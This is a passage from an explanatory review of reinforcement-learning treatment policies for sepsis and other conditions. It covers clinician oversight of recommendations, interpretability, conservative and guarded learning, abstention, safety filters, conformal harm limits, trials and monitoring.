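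In a second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect, and they still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2. In practice, doctors know more about their patients than a label, but these physicians had no medical knowledge of the invented disease. It was reasonable for them to follow the labels at first. But a treatment policy could create the same problem if it predicted that a drug would have little benefit for an unusual group, and doctors therefore withheld the drug and rarely saw its effect on that group.

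### Acting on a doubt

In the simulated ward, Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they would stop a recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. A more widely quoted figure of 92% also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have prevented the mistake.

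The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system gave unsafe recommendations for 50 of 1,000 patients, and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation. They would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so 87% of the recommendations they rejected would have been safe. A hospital might respond by pressing its doctors to reject fewer recommendations, which could let more unsafe ones through.

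Colleagues can also influence the decision. After one unsafe recommendation to each physician, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted a recommendation they had just said they would stop. However, unsafe advice raised physicians' requests for a second opinion from 40% to 57%. That protection depends on someone being available to give one, and the simulation had no time pressure or competing emergencies.

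Clinicians may also accept advice they doubt. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, reports that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice. Specialists working in their own field may find it easier to act on their doubts.

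### Reviewing the whole model before use

The case for readability is stronger when experts review a model before anyone uses it to treat patients, because they can take hours, look up the original records and ask the developers questions. A team that spent 15 minutes on each of the 19 regions in Zhang and colleagues' hypotension policy would finish in less than five hours. By comparison, doctors in the paper-based experiments with the AI Clinician took about 80 seconds to read a case and prescribe two drugs.

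Someone reviewing the model can check whether a rule makes sense for everyone it covers, which patients it leaves out, and whether another branch contradicts it. A doctor at the bedside has to decide whether one recommendation suits one patient, and may never see the rest of the model.

Reviews of whole models have found faults that accuracy scores did not reveal. Doctors recognised the danger in the asthma rule even though it predicted deaths correctly in the records, and Zhang and colleagues saw that two of their policies withheld treatment from patients with the most severe hypotension. Neither discovery depended on a doctor reading the model correctly during an emergency.

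Expert review is still fallible. The intensivist, for example, found a reason to accept a surprisingly low blood pressure threshold in the hypotension reward. When experts review a post hoc explanation, their corrections can also change the explanation without changing the model. In a study by He and colleagues, three specialists criticised the explanations of an insulin dosing model, and the researchers then added rules that made the explanations agree with medical knowledge. The share of explanation items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the dosing model didn't change.

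In one case, a patient's after-lunch glucose rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L after their insulin was reduced. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which made no medical sense. The revised explanation showed it as a reason to raise the dose. If the original explanation was a poor approximation of the model, this was an improvement. But if the model really did lower the dose for that reason, the revision hid a dangerous fault. With a decision tree, the specialists would have had to correct the rule that sets the dose.

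### How far Rudin and Ghassemi disagree

Rudin (2019) makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A post hoc explanation can't match an unreadable model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are. Rudin also argues that researchers with well-structured data can often build a readable model as accurate as an unreadable one.

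Rudin also argues that people often have to combine a model's output with information it lacks, which is difficult if they don't know what the model has already taken into account. In the case of the man with pneumonia, a doctor who can see that a tree never uses heart failure knows to consider it separately.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn against relying on explanations to justify decisions about individual patients. An explanation may look plausible and still be wrong, and doctors tend to fill its gaps with their own assumptions about what the model used. They recommend thorough validation, especially on patients and hospitals outside the training data, as a better basis for trust. But they accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model as a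 whole.

The two sides agree that post hoc explanations are an unreliable guide to single decisions, and both see value in inspecting a whole model. Rudin and colleagues have written elsewhere that a readable model may give people good reason to distrust it. The two sides disagree mainly about what should replace post hoc explanations. Rudin would use a readable model instead of an unreadable one, while Ghassemi and colleagues would accept an unreadable model that has passed rigorous validation.

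The medical experiments don't settle whether clinicians catch bad recommendations by reading the model, because none of them gave doctors a complete treatment policy that was interpretable by design. They do support the criticism of post hoc explanations that both sides share. The apartment experiment did use a readable model, and its result suggests that readability alone can't be relied on to reveal errors in unusual cases.

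Validation is least informative for patients unlike the training cohort, because even a large test may include only a handful of them. Reading a model doesn't require similar patients and can show that the model ignores something important, but someone still has to know that the missing factor matters. A specialist who reviews the tree in advance could notice that heart failure is missing and have a warning printed beside the branch that recommends more fluid. The doctor treating the man with pneumonia would then have to check for heart failure, but wouldn't have to notice that the tree leaves it out.

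## Limiting what the system may recommend for unfamiliar patients

A printed warning about heart failure protects patients only from a danger that a specialist foresaw. Developers can also restrict a system to recommendations that stay close to the treatments and patients in the records, or have it give no advice. Most of these safeguards rely on the new patient responding to treatment as the recorded patients did.

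### What 30 similar patients can show

The simplest safeguard is a support rule, under which the system recommends a treatment only if enough similar patients received it. Suppose the rule requires 30 patients, and 30 patients similar to the man with pneumonia received 500 mL of fluid without coming to harm. If the true risk of harm is $p$, the chance that $n$ patients all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

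$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 patients the limit is 9.5%, so these records don't rule out harm to nearly one in ten such patients. The 19-region hypotension policy described earlier required 20 similar patients, which gives a limit of 14% even if none of them was harmed. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ patients, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 patients.

The number of similar patients depends on how similarity is defined. The figures below are invented, and each row adds a requirement to those above it.

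| Who counts as similar | Patients who received the fluid | Upper limit if none came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 600 | 0.5% |
| Lactate of at least 4 mmol/L | 150 | 2.0% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Heart failure | 4 | 53% |

A loose definition gives a lower limit, but for a more varied group. An average risk of 2% could mean that fluid harms everyone in a subgroup of 2% of the patients. A strict definition describes the man better but leaves too few patients to learn from. An analyst could not even calculate the last row for him, because the records omit heart failure.

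The calculation also assumes that doctors did not select the 30 patients for their ability to tolerate fluid. If doctors saw signs of heart failure at the bedside and withheld fluid from those patients, the 30 uneventful records are weak evidence of how fluid would affect him.

### Restricting the choice of treatment

Conservative Q-learning discourages rare treatments while the policy is being learned. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, explains that the method adds a penalty to the usual training objective. In the form given by *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm minimises

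$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}^{\pi}Q(s,a)\bigr)^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\mu}[Q(s,a)]\right]$$

The first part keeps each value close to $\mathcal{B}^{\pi}Q$, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second part lowers the values of doses that the new policy $\pi$ favours and raises those of doses clinicians gave. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength and is often between 1 and 10, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

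The original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proves that the policy's estimated value is then a lower bound on its true value. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, this requires a suitable choice of $\alpha$. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how far below the true value the estimate falls when there is no approximation error. The gap depends on

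$$\sum_a \frac{\bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\mu(a \mid s)\bigr)^2}{\hat\mu(a \mid s)}$$

If the policy always picks a dose that clinicians gave half the time, this sum is 1. It is 9 for a dose they gave 10% of the time and 99 for one they gave 1% of the time.

Because these are proportions, not numbers of patients, a dose that 5 out of 10 patients received incurs the same penalty as one that 5,000 out of 10,000 received, although the first has far less evidence behind it. A different conservative algorithm, in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), sets the penalty by how many times each action occurs in each state. That suits rare patients better, but it requires states that recur often enough for the counts to be useful.

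Conservative Q-learning applies its penalty only in recorded states, so a neural network still extrapolates to states that never occur in the records. The lower bound also does not protect against confounding. In the stroke study described earlier, policies trained this way appeared to outperform doctors until the analysis adjusted the reward for severity.

Keeping recommendations close to what doctors already do also preserves the faults in their practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested conservative Q-learning on simulated walking tasks, using data that mixed expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the share of random behaviour increased. Similarly, if most doctors give too much fluid, a system strongly penalised for departing from their practice will favour giving too much.

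#### Offering several treatments

A policy can also leave part of the choice to the doctor. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed policies that list every treatment with nearly the best expected return. Their rule is

$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value in state $s$, and $\zeta$ is the fraction of that value the hospital will tolerate losing. With $\zeta = 0.05$, the list contains every dose worth at least 76 for a patient with a best value of 80, and every dose worth at least 19 for a sicker patient with a best value of 20. Tang and colleagues chose a proportional margin because a fixed loss of four points could be devastating for the sicker patient.

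$Q^{\pi}$ is the value if the doctor picks the worst dose from every later list. If the rule were based on the best later doses instead, small losses could accumulate. With a reward only at the end, 18 choices that each lose 5% could leave $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of the best value.

Tang and colleagues prove that their rule keeps the total loss within $\zeta$ if rewards are never negative and a patient never returns to an earlier state. Real patients can return to an earlier state, for example when their blood pressure falls again, so the proof doesn't cover the 750-cluster sepsis model that the researchers also studied. Adding the time step to the state would prevent such returns but spread the same records over many more states.

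For the man with pneumonia, a list containing both 250 and 500 mL would let a doctor who knows about his heart failure choose the smaller dose. But the estimated values still come from other patients, so every dose on the list could be wrong for him. In the experiment with complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw two or three options chose only about as well as those without advice. Pragmatic policy development has a different limitation because its lists contain the most common treatments, whether or not these are nearly equal in value.

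### Keeping the patient's course within known territory

A series of ordinary doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore restrict states as well as actions in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They train a classifier, called the guardian, to recognise unfamiliar combinations of state and treatment. It estimates how densely the recorded combinations surround a new one and classes the new one as unfamiliar if that density is below a threshold, which is set so that a chosen share of the records, such as 5%, falls below it.

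The algorithm then simulates the patient's course and looks for the policy with the highest return that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \hat g(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \bar c$$

where $\hat g$ is 1 for an unfamiliar combination and 0 otherwise, $\hat P$ is the estimated dynamics, and $\bar c$ is the limit. Separate constraints discourage courses in which oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

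Yan and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the patient's course stays within the region covered by the data for a set number of steps. The guarantee depends partly on how accurately the guardian identifies that region. Let $N$ be the number of recorded combinations and $m$ the margin between the share of records that the guardian may exclude and the share assumed in the theory. The theorem limits the chance of misidentifying the region to $e^{-2N^2m}$, but the proof gives $e^{-2Nm^2}$. With a margin of 0.01, reducing this chance to 5% takes 13 observations by the first formula and about 15,000 by the second. The study's 18,923 intensive care stays provide enough observations for the second formula, but the proof assumes that observations are independent, and successive measurements of one patient are not independent.

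In tests on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, adding the guardian to a policy trained in a simulator raised its agreement with clinicians from almost zero to 55%. Estimated mortality with the guardian was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care. However, the mortality estimates came from the same kind of nearest-neighbour simulator used to train the policy, so an error in the simulated effects of treatment could have both shaped the policy and made its estimated mortality too low.

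Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but it also raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%. The guardian may have ruled out some better treatments, or the 4.9% estimate may have been too low because it included simulated courses outside the data. The study's results don't show which explanation is correct.

The guarantee has two weaknesses for an unfamiliar patient. The constraint is an average over all patients, so a policy can satisfy it while taking a few of them far outside the known region. The constraint also relies on the estimated dynamics, so if fluid affects the man with pneumonia differently because of his heart failure, his actual course can leave the known region even though his simulated course stays inside it.

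Yan and colleagues kept 13 features, mostly measurements that correlated with the organ-failure score, and these do not include blood pressure or lactate. The guardian would therefore treat patients with pressures of 58 and 90 mmHg as identical if their 13 features matched.

### Withholding or changing a single recommendation

A system can also check each patient when a doctor asks for advice. One check measures how close the patient's state is to the recorded ones, as the guardian does. Another measures how much the outputs of several trained models differ.

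Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained 25 models for sepsis treatment on different random samples of MIMIC-III. The models disagreed more about patients who had few similar cases in the data. Disagreement also rose as patients approached death and fell as survivors approached discharge. This pattern is useful because doctors would want a warning for the sickest patients.

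The researchers combined this uncertainty, $u$, with the estimated value of each treatment and the probability $G$ that clinicians would give it:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \beta\,\text{softmax}\bigl(\tilde Q(s,a)\bigr) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The softmax function converts the values into positive numbers that add up to 1. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to the estimated values and less to the probability that clinicians would choose each option, while $\lambda$ sets the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose giving a vasopressor has a converted value of 0.5, a clinician probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while giving no treatment has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.8$ and no penalty, the vasopressor scores higher, 0.44 to 0.36. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 makes giving no treatment score higher, 0.31 to 0.29.

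Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on the same records can all miss what those records leave out. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that their models consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them less often. They note that the records did not include families' decisions to stop treatment.

The score also always ranks one treatment first, even if every treatment is highly uncertain. To abstain, the system needs a further threshold for uncertainty, above which it gives no advice. A strict threshold blocks more bad recommendations than a loose one, but it also withholds advice from many patients whom the system could have helped.

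Abstention can also affect some groups much more than others. Suppose a system abstains for 500 of 10,000 patients, and 150 of these belong to a minority group of 500. The overall rate is 5%, but it is 30% in the minority group and 3.7% among everyone else. A hospital that reported only the overall rate would miss this difference. The minority group avoids some poorly supported advice, but the patients for whom the system abstains also miss any benefit from its recommendations.

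Learned deferral replaces the fixed threshold with a second model, which predicts whether the system or the clinician would do better for each patient. In the sepsis study with complex cases, such a model might defer to clinicians for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. But even for these patients, the estimate that the system would do worse than clinicians was uncertain, and estimates for rarer groups would be more uncertain. The deferral model is also subject to the problems of off-policy evaluation.

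#### Runtime safety filters

A runtime filter checks each recommended dose against fixed medical rules and changes any dose that breaks one. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) tested such a filter on a sepsis benchmark built from MIMIC-III, using four rules derived from international sepsis guidelines. A policy trained with a penalty for breaking the rules had a violation rate of 22.88%, and adding the filter reduced it to 0.41%. This is a 98.2% reduction, although the paper's abstract gives 97.2%.

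The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. The reported survival rate of 78.4% is for the policy before filtering, so it may not apply to the combined system. Each change can also lead the patient to states the original policy would have avoided. The ventilator policy that could move only one level at a time partly avoided this problem, because its developers evaluated it with the restriction in place.

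A filter doesn't need similar patients in the records, and doctors can read its rules. A rule that forbids more than a certain dose does so for every patient whose measurements are correct. But a rule can be wrong for an individual. For example, a rule that requires fluid for low blood pressure and high lactate could turn a suitably cautious recommendation for the man with pneumonia into a dangerous one.

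### Limiting the share of patients who come to harm

A treatment can improve the average outcome while harming many people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, developed a method in September 2026 that limits this harm directly. It applies to a single decision between treatment and no treatment, with an outcome that is either good ($Y = 1$) or bad ($Y = 0$). For a harm limit $h$, the policy must satisfy

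$$P\bigl(Y(1) < Y(0),\ \pi(X) = 1\bigr) \le h$$

where $X$ describes the patient, $\pi(X) = 1$ means treatment, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the patient's outcomes with and without it. A patient comes to harm if treatment leads to a bad outcome that would otherwise have been good.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so the method counts patients whom treatment might have harmed. One count covers treated patients who did badly, and the other covers untreated patients who did well, since treatment might have made them worse. For each kind of patient, the method uses whichever count a model predicts will give the tighter limit on harm. If 90% recover with a drug and 60% recover without it, the drug can harm at most the 10% who do badly on it.

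The method then compares the new patient with a calibration sample, a set of patients that played no part in training the models. If $k$ of the $n$ calibration patients might have come to harm and looked at least as suitable for treatment as the new patient, then in the simplest case

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+n}$$

The policy treats the new patient only if $p$ is at most $h$. Suppose $h$ is 5% and there are 199 calibration patients. The policy would treat the patient if $k = 7$, because $p$ is 4%, but not if $k = 12$, because $p$ is 6.5%.

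In a randomised experiment, the limit on the harm rate holds for any sample size, even if the models that rank patients are poor. The proof assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration sample. With ordinary medical records, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. It also requires that the records contain every confounder and that either the model of treatment decisions or the models of outcomes are accurate. In simulations where both kinds of model were wrong, the harm rate sometimes exceeded the limit by a moderate amount.

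Jin and Egami tested the method on real data from conversations with ChatGPT intended to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. With a harm limit of 2.5%, the policy offered the conversation to 605 of 667 people, and its estimated harm rate was 2.47%, compared with 3.92% for offering it to everyone. The method excluded few people, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform with drugs.

The limit applies to the share of all patients who are treated and harmed, not the share of treated patients who are harmed. If a policy with a 5% limit treats only 10% of patients, it could harm half of those it treats. The method also does not cover choosing among 25 dose combinations at each of 18 steps. Even if a hospital could apply a 5% limit separately at each step, the limits would add up to 90%.

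The limit can also fail when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the policy gives every patient a drug that harms 30% of those with unrecorded heart failure and 2% of other patients. If 5% of the calibration sample has unrecorded heart failure, the overall harm rate is 3.4%, which is within a 5% limit. At a hospital where 25% of patients have it, the rate is 9%, which exceeds the limit.

Jin and Egami describe an extension that reweights the calibration sample to match a new population. This works only if the records include the relevant differences and patients with the same recorded features respond the same way. They also suggest calibrating separately within each group, so that a high rate in a minority isn't masked by a low one in the majority, but small groups may then receive no treatment. With 12 calibration patients, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/13, or 7.7%, so a policy with a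 5% limit would never treat anyone in that group.

### Preparing for a different response to treatment

Robust reinforcement learning allows for uncertain dynamics. The analyst defines a range of possible responses to treatment, and the algorithm looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected return, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of dynamics that the analyst considers possible.

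*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to prostate cancer. Continuous treatment with abiraterone suppresses drug-sensitive cells and lets resistant cells grow without competition. A readable rule called AT50 therefore pauses the drug when a blood marker, PSA, falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to that starting value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients on AT50, the median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice that of a comparison group on continuous treatment.

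Xie and colleagues simulated patients with a model of competing cancer cells, fitted to the records of 32 people. They varied how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones and how fast both grow. An adversary, a second algorithm trained to make the policy fail, could choose among 32 versions of these dynamics. The table gives the average months before progression and, in brackets, the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it would have with continuous treatment.

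| Simulated dynamics | Ordinary learned policy | Robust policy | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 50.4 (0.2%) | 48.8 (0.0%) | 29.6 (28.4%) | 15.8 |
| Adversary chooses in 25% of months | 39.1 (12.2%) | 46.6 (1.3%) | 17.9 (45.9%) | 15.7 |
| Adversary chooses every month | 17.5 (29.1%) | 23.3 (0.6%) | 11.7 (65.1%) | 12.7 |

The robust policy lost only 1.6 months when the dynamics were as expected and did much better when they changed. It also did better with PSA errors of up to about 20%, which were not part of its training, lasting 38.7 months compared with 33.0 for the ordinary learned policy. AT50 was the only readable adaptive rule, but its simplicity did not make it more robust, and it did worse than both learned policies in every row.

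All these results come from simulations. The policy performed similarly on versions of the dynamics it had not trained on, but those versions came from the same distribution as the training ones. A tumour that developed a new kind of resistance could behave in a way that none of the versions included. For sepsis, the analyst would have to decide how much the effect of fluid might vary between patients. A narrow range could exclude the man with heart failure, while a very wide one could make every dose look dangerous.

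### Which protections remain when a patient differs

Unusual recorded values are easier to guard against than an unusual response with no recorded cause.

| Safeguard | Patient with unusual recorded values | Unusual response with no recorded cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | No penalty in states absent from the records | No protection |
| List of near-equal treatments | Depends on extrapolated values | Only if the doctor knows the cause and the list includes a suitable dose |
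| Guarded learning | Avoids unfamiliar courses on average | Simulated course may be wrong |
| Abstention | Can withhold advice | Usually gives advice as normal |
| Runtime filter | Still enforces its rules | Still enforces them, even if they don't suit the patient |
| Conformal policy | Limit holds on average if the population is the same | Limit holds on average if such patients are no more common than in the calibration sample |
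| Robust policy | Protects only within the chosen range of dynamics | Protects only within the chosen range of dynamics |

The conformal limit's guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each patient, and even that can fail when new patients differ from the calibration sample. The guarantees for conservative, list-based and guarded policies fail if the estimated treatment effects are wrong for the new patient. A robust policy can tolerate only the errors in these estimates that the analyst allowed for.

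Combining safeguards helps when they use different information. If a support rule, a guardian and 25 models all lack heart failure as a variable, they would probably classify the man with pneumonia as a familiar patient. To catch this, the system could prompt the doctor for information about heart failure, pregnancy and other important missing variables before it recommends a dose, and withhold its advice if the answer reveals a condition that the records did not cover.

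## Trials, monitoring and legal requirements

A prompt about heart failure protects the man with pneumonia only if his doctor answers it correctly. Old records can't show whether doctors will answer correctly, or what happens to patients once a system's advice changes their treatment. Hospitals can study both in stages, starting with tests that put no patient at risk.

### From a finished model to routine care

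In local validation, a hospital runs the finished model on its own past records. This can reveal wrong units, missing variables and a different mix of patients. Even widely used models need this check. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and that 88% of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). For a treatment policy, a hospital can also count how many of its patients fall outside the support of the training records. But it still has to estimate the policy's effect by off-policy evaluation, and confounding can bias that estimate.

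Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting standard for studies of prediction models, describe their patients, how they handled missing data and how the model performed in important subgroups. Another hospital can then compare its patients with those in the study. The standard omits some information that readers need to judge a treatment policy, such as the effective sample size.

The next step is to run the system silently, so that it produces recommendations for current patients but their doctors don't see them. This shows whether the data have arrived by the time a decision is due, which was a concern with chronic illnesses in Utrecht.

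During silent running, researchers can also ask doctors why they disagreed with a recommendation while they still remember the patient. Zhang and colleagues could not find such reasons in the notes of 50 hypotension patients. A doctor interviewed the same day might explain that the man with pneumonia received little fluid because of his heart failure, and the developers would learn about the missing variable before the recommendations harmed anyone. But rare conditions may not come up. If a condition affects one patient in 200, there is a 22% chance that none of 300 patients will have it.

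In supervised early use, a few trained doctors see the recommendations, and a senior colleague checks each dose before the patient receives it. This stage can show whether doctors understand the advice, how often they override it and whether it slows them down. Under DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for small early studies, researchers should report how people used the system and what errors and harms occurred. Such studies don't show how safe the system would be without the senior colleague's checks, and a few dozen patients are too few to reveal rare harms.

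A randomised trial can show whether patients do better because of the system, without the confounding that affects old records. It measures the combined effect of the recommendations, the doctors' responses and the care that follows.

A trial's average result may still provide little evidence about unusual patients. A trial needs about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%. If 5% of them have heart failure, the trial includes only about 150 such patients. Detecting the same benefit in that group alone would take a trial of about 59,000 patients.

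#### Monitoring after adoption

A trial also can't show how a system will perform after conditions change. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes model drift, in which a model can get worse as documentation, clinical practice, the mix of patients or monitoring technology changes. A hospital can watch for drift by tracking missing data, abstentions, overrides and outcomes, overall and within groups.

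Small groups are hard to monitor. Suppose a hospital uses the system for 1,000 patients a year, 50 of whom belong to an unusual group with a 5% risk of serious harm. The hospital investigates if five or more people in the group come to harm in a year. It would investigate a false alarm in about 10% of years, and if the risk doubled to 10%, it would miss the change in 43% of years. Combining data from several hospitals and reviewing every serious harm individually would both help.

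A successful policy also changes the records that the hospital uses to monitor it. Once doctors follow nearly every recommendation, few patients receive any other treatment, so the records contain little evidence of whether an alternative has become better.

The hospital should decide before adoption what would make it withdraw the system. Reasons could include a death linked to a recommendation, a sharp rise in missing measurements or worse outcomes in one group. With a decision tree, the hospital could suspend one branch and keep the rest, but it would need to check the effects, because patients treated differently at one step may reach different branches later.

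### A safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) provides part of the evidence for a safety case for the AI Clinician. It uses a method called AMLAS, which links each hazard to a safety requirement for the model and to evidence about whether the model meets it.

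Four hazards, defined from expert opinion and published research, represent decisions to give too little or too much treatment. The table shows how often clinicians in MIMIC-III made these decisions when the relevant conditions were present.

| Hazard | Time steps with these conditions | Clinicians' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
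| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

In three of the four situations, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians made. In the situation with low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then added a 30-point penalty to the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the model.

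Across 984,269 time steps, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079, and the model retrained with a penalty for such decisions recommended 18,929, still 88% of the clinicians' total. A penalty only makes the model less likely to recommend a hazardous decision, whereas a runtime filter can block it.

Some of these decisions may also have been right for the patient. Festor and colleagues note that their data probably included dying patients whose doctors deliberately left low blood pressure untreated. They also mention patients with bleeding around the brain, who may need unusually high blood pressure. Penalising these decisions could make the policy worse for patients who need unusual care.

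None of the four hazards covers the man with pneumonia and heart failure. His blood pressure of 58 mmHg is above the 55 mmHg limit for very low pressure, and 500 mL over four hours is about half the rate that counts as maximum fluid. The researchers say a fully developed system should also address other hazards, including giving fluid to patients with explicitly labelled heart failure. That addition would still not cover him, because his heart failure is unrecorded. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they did not test the model on a ward.

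### How far treatment policies have come

Most learned treatment policies have been tested only on old records. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2023), a systematic review, covered 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers published up to March 2022. All reported that reinforcement learning outperformed clinicians, but only in retrospective data. The review rated every article at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers had evaluated the policies, and found no study that demonstrated better patient outcomes.

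Progress has been slow since then. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described most of the evidence on AI for individual fluid treatment as retrospective and suitable mainly for generating hypotheses. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, tested a policy for drugs that remove excess fluid, but only in a retrospective simulation at one hospital. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* presents a policy for treating a stomach infection and states that it should not yet be used to make decisions about new patients.

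#### Insulin dosing

Diabetes research has gone further. In 2023, researchers reported taking a reinforcement learning system for insulin from simulation to a proof-of-concept trial with hospital patients. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial of another machine learning system in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They do not describe it as reinforcement learning, so the trial shows what careful testing of an AI dosing system can achieve but does not show that offline reinforcement learning works.

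The trial included 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. In one group, the system recommended insulin doses and physicians reviewed them each morning. In the other, senior specialists chose the doses. Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 6 points as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, and the interval excluded a loss that large.

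Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), but with 75 patients in the AI group, the upper limit on that risk is still about 3.9%. Physicians followed 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, which shows that the system fitted into their work, but not that they would have caught a bad recommendation.

Ying and colleagues excluded pregnant women and patients with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease. If the man with pneumonia also had diabetes, his sepsis would have kept him out of the trial. All the patients were in specialist diabetes wards, and the researchers call for further studies in specific patient groups.

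*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week randomised trial with 84 adults who had type 1 diabetes. An app recommended new insulin doses each week, while the control group used a calculator that did not adapt. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over several months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the app (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

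Insulin is easier to test than sepsis treatment because glucose readings show the effect of a dose within hours, and doctors can adjust the next dose if a patient responds unusually. A patient in septic shock may die before doctors can learn from a mistake. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. Success with one method is therefore weak evidence for another.

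#### Vasopressin and fluids

In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on a randomised trial of starting vasopressin earlier, the general strategy that the OVISS results had seemed to support. Starting the drug earlier did not reduce deaths or other bad outcomes.

This is probably the VASSPR trial, led by the American hospital group Intermountain Health. The University of Aberdeen says it compares two commonly used thresholds for adding vasopressin, one lower and one higher. Hospitals alternated between the two strategies each month in a random order, according to Syfrah (2024). *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists an enrolment of 2,050 patients.

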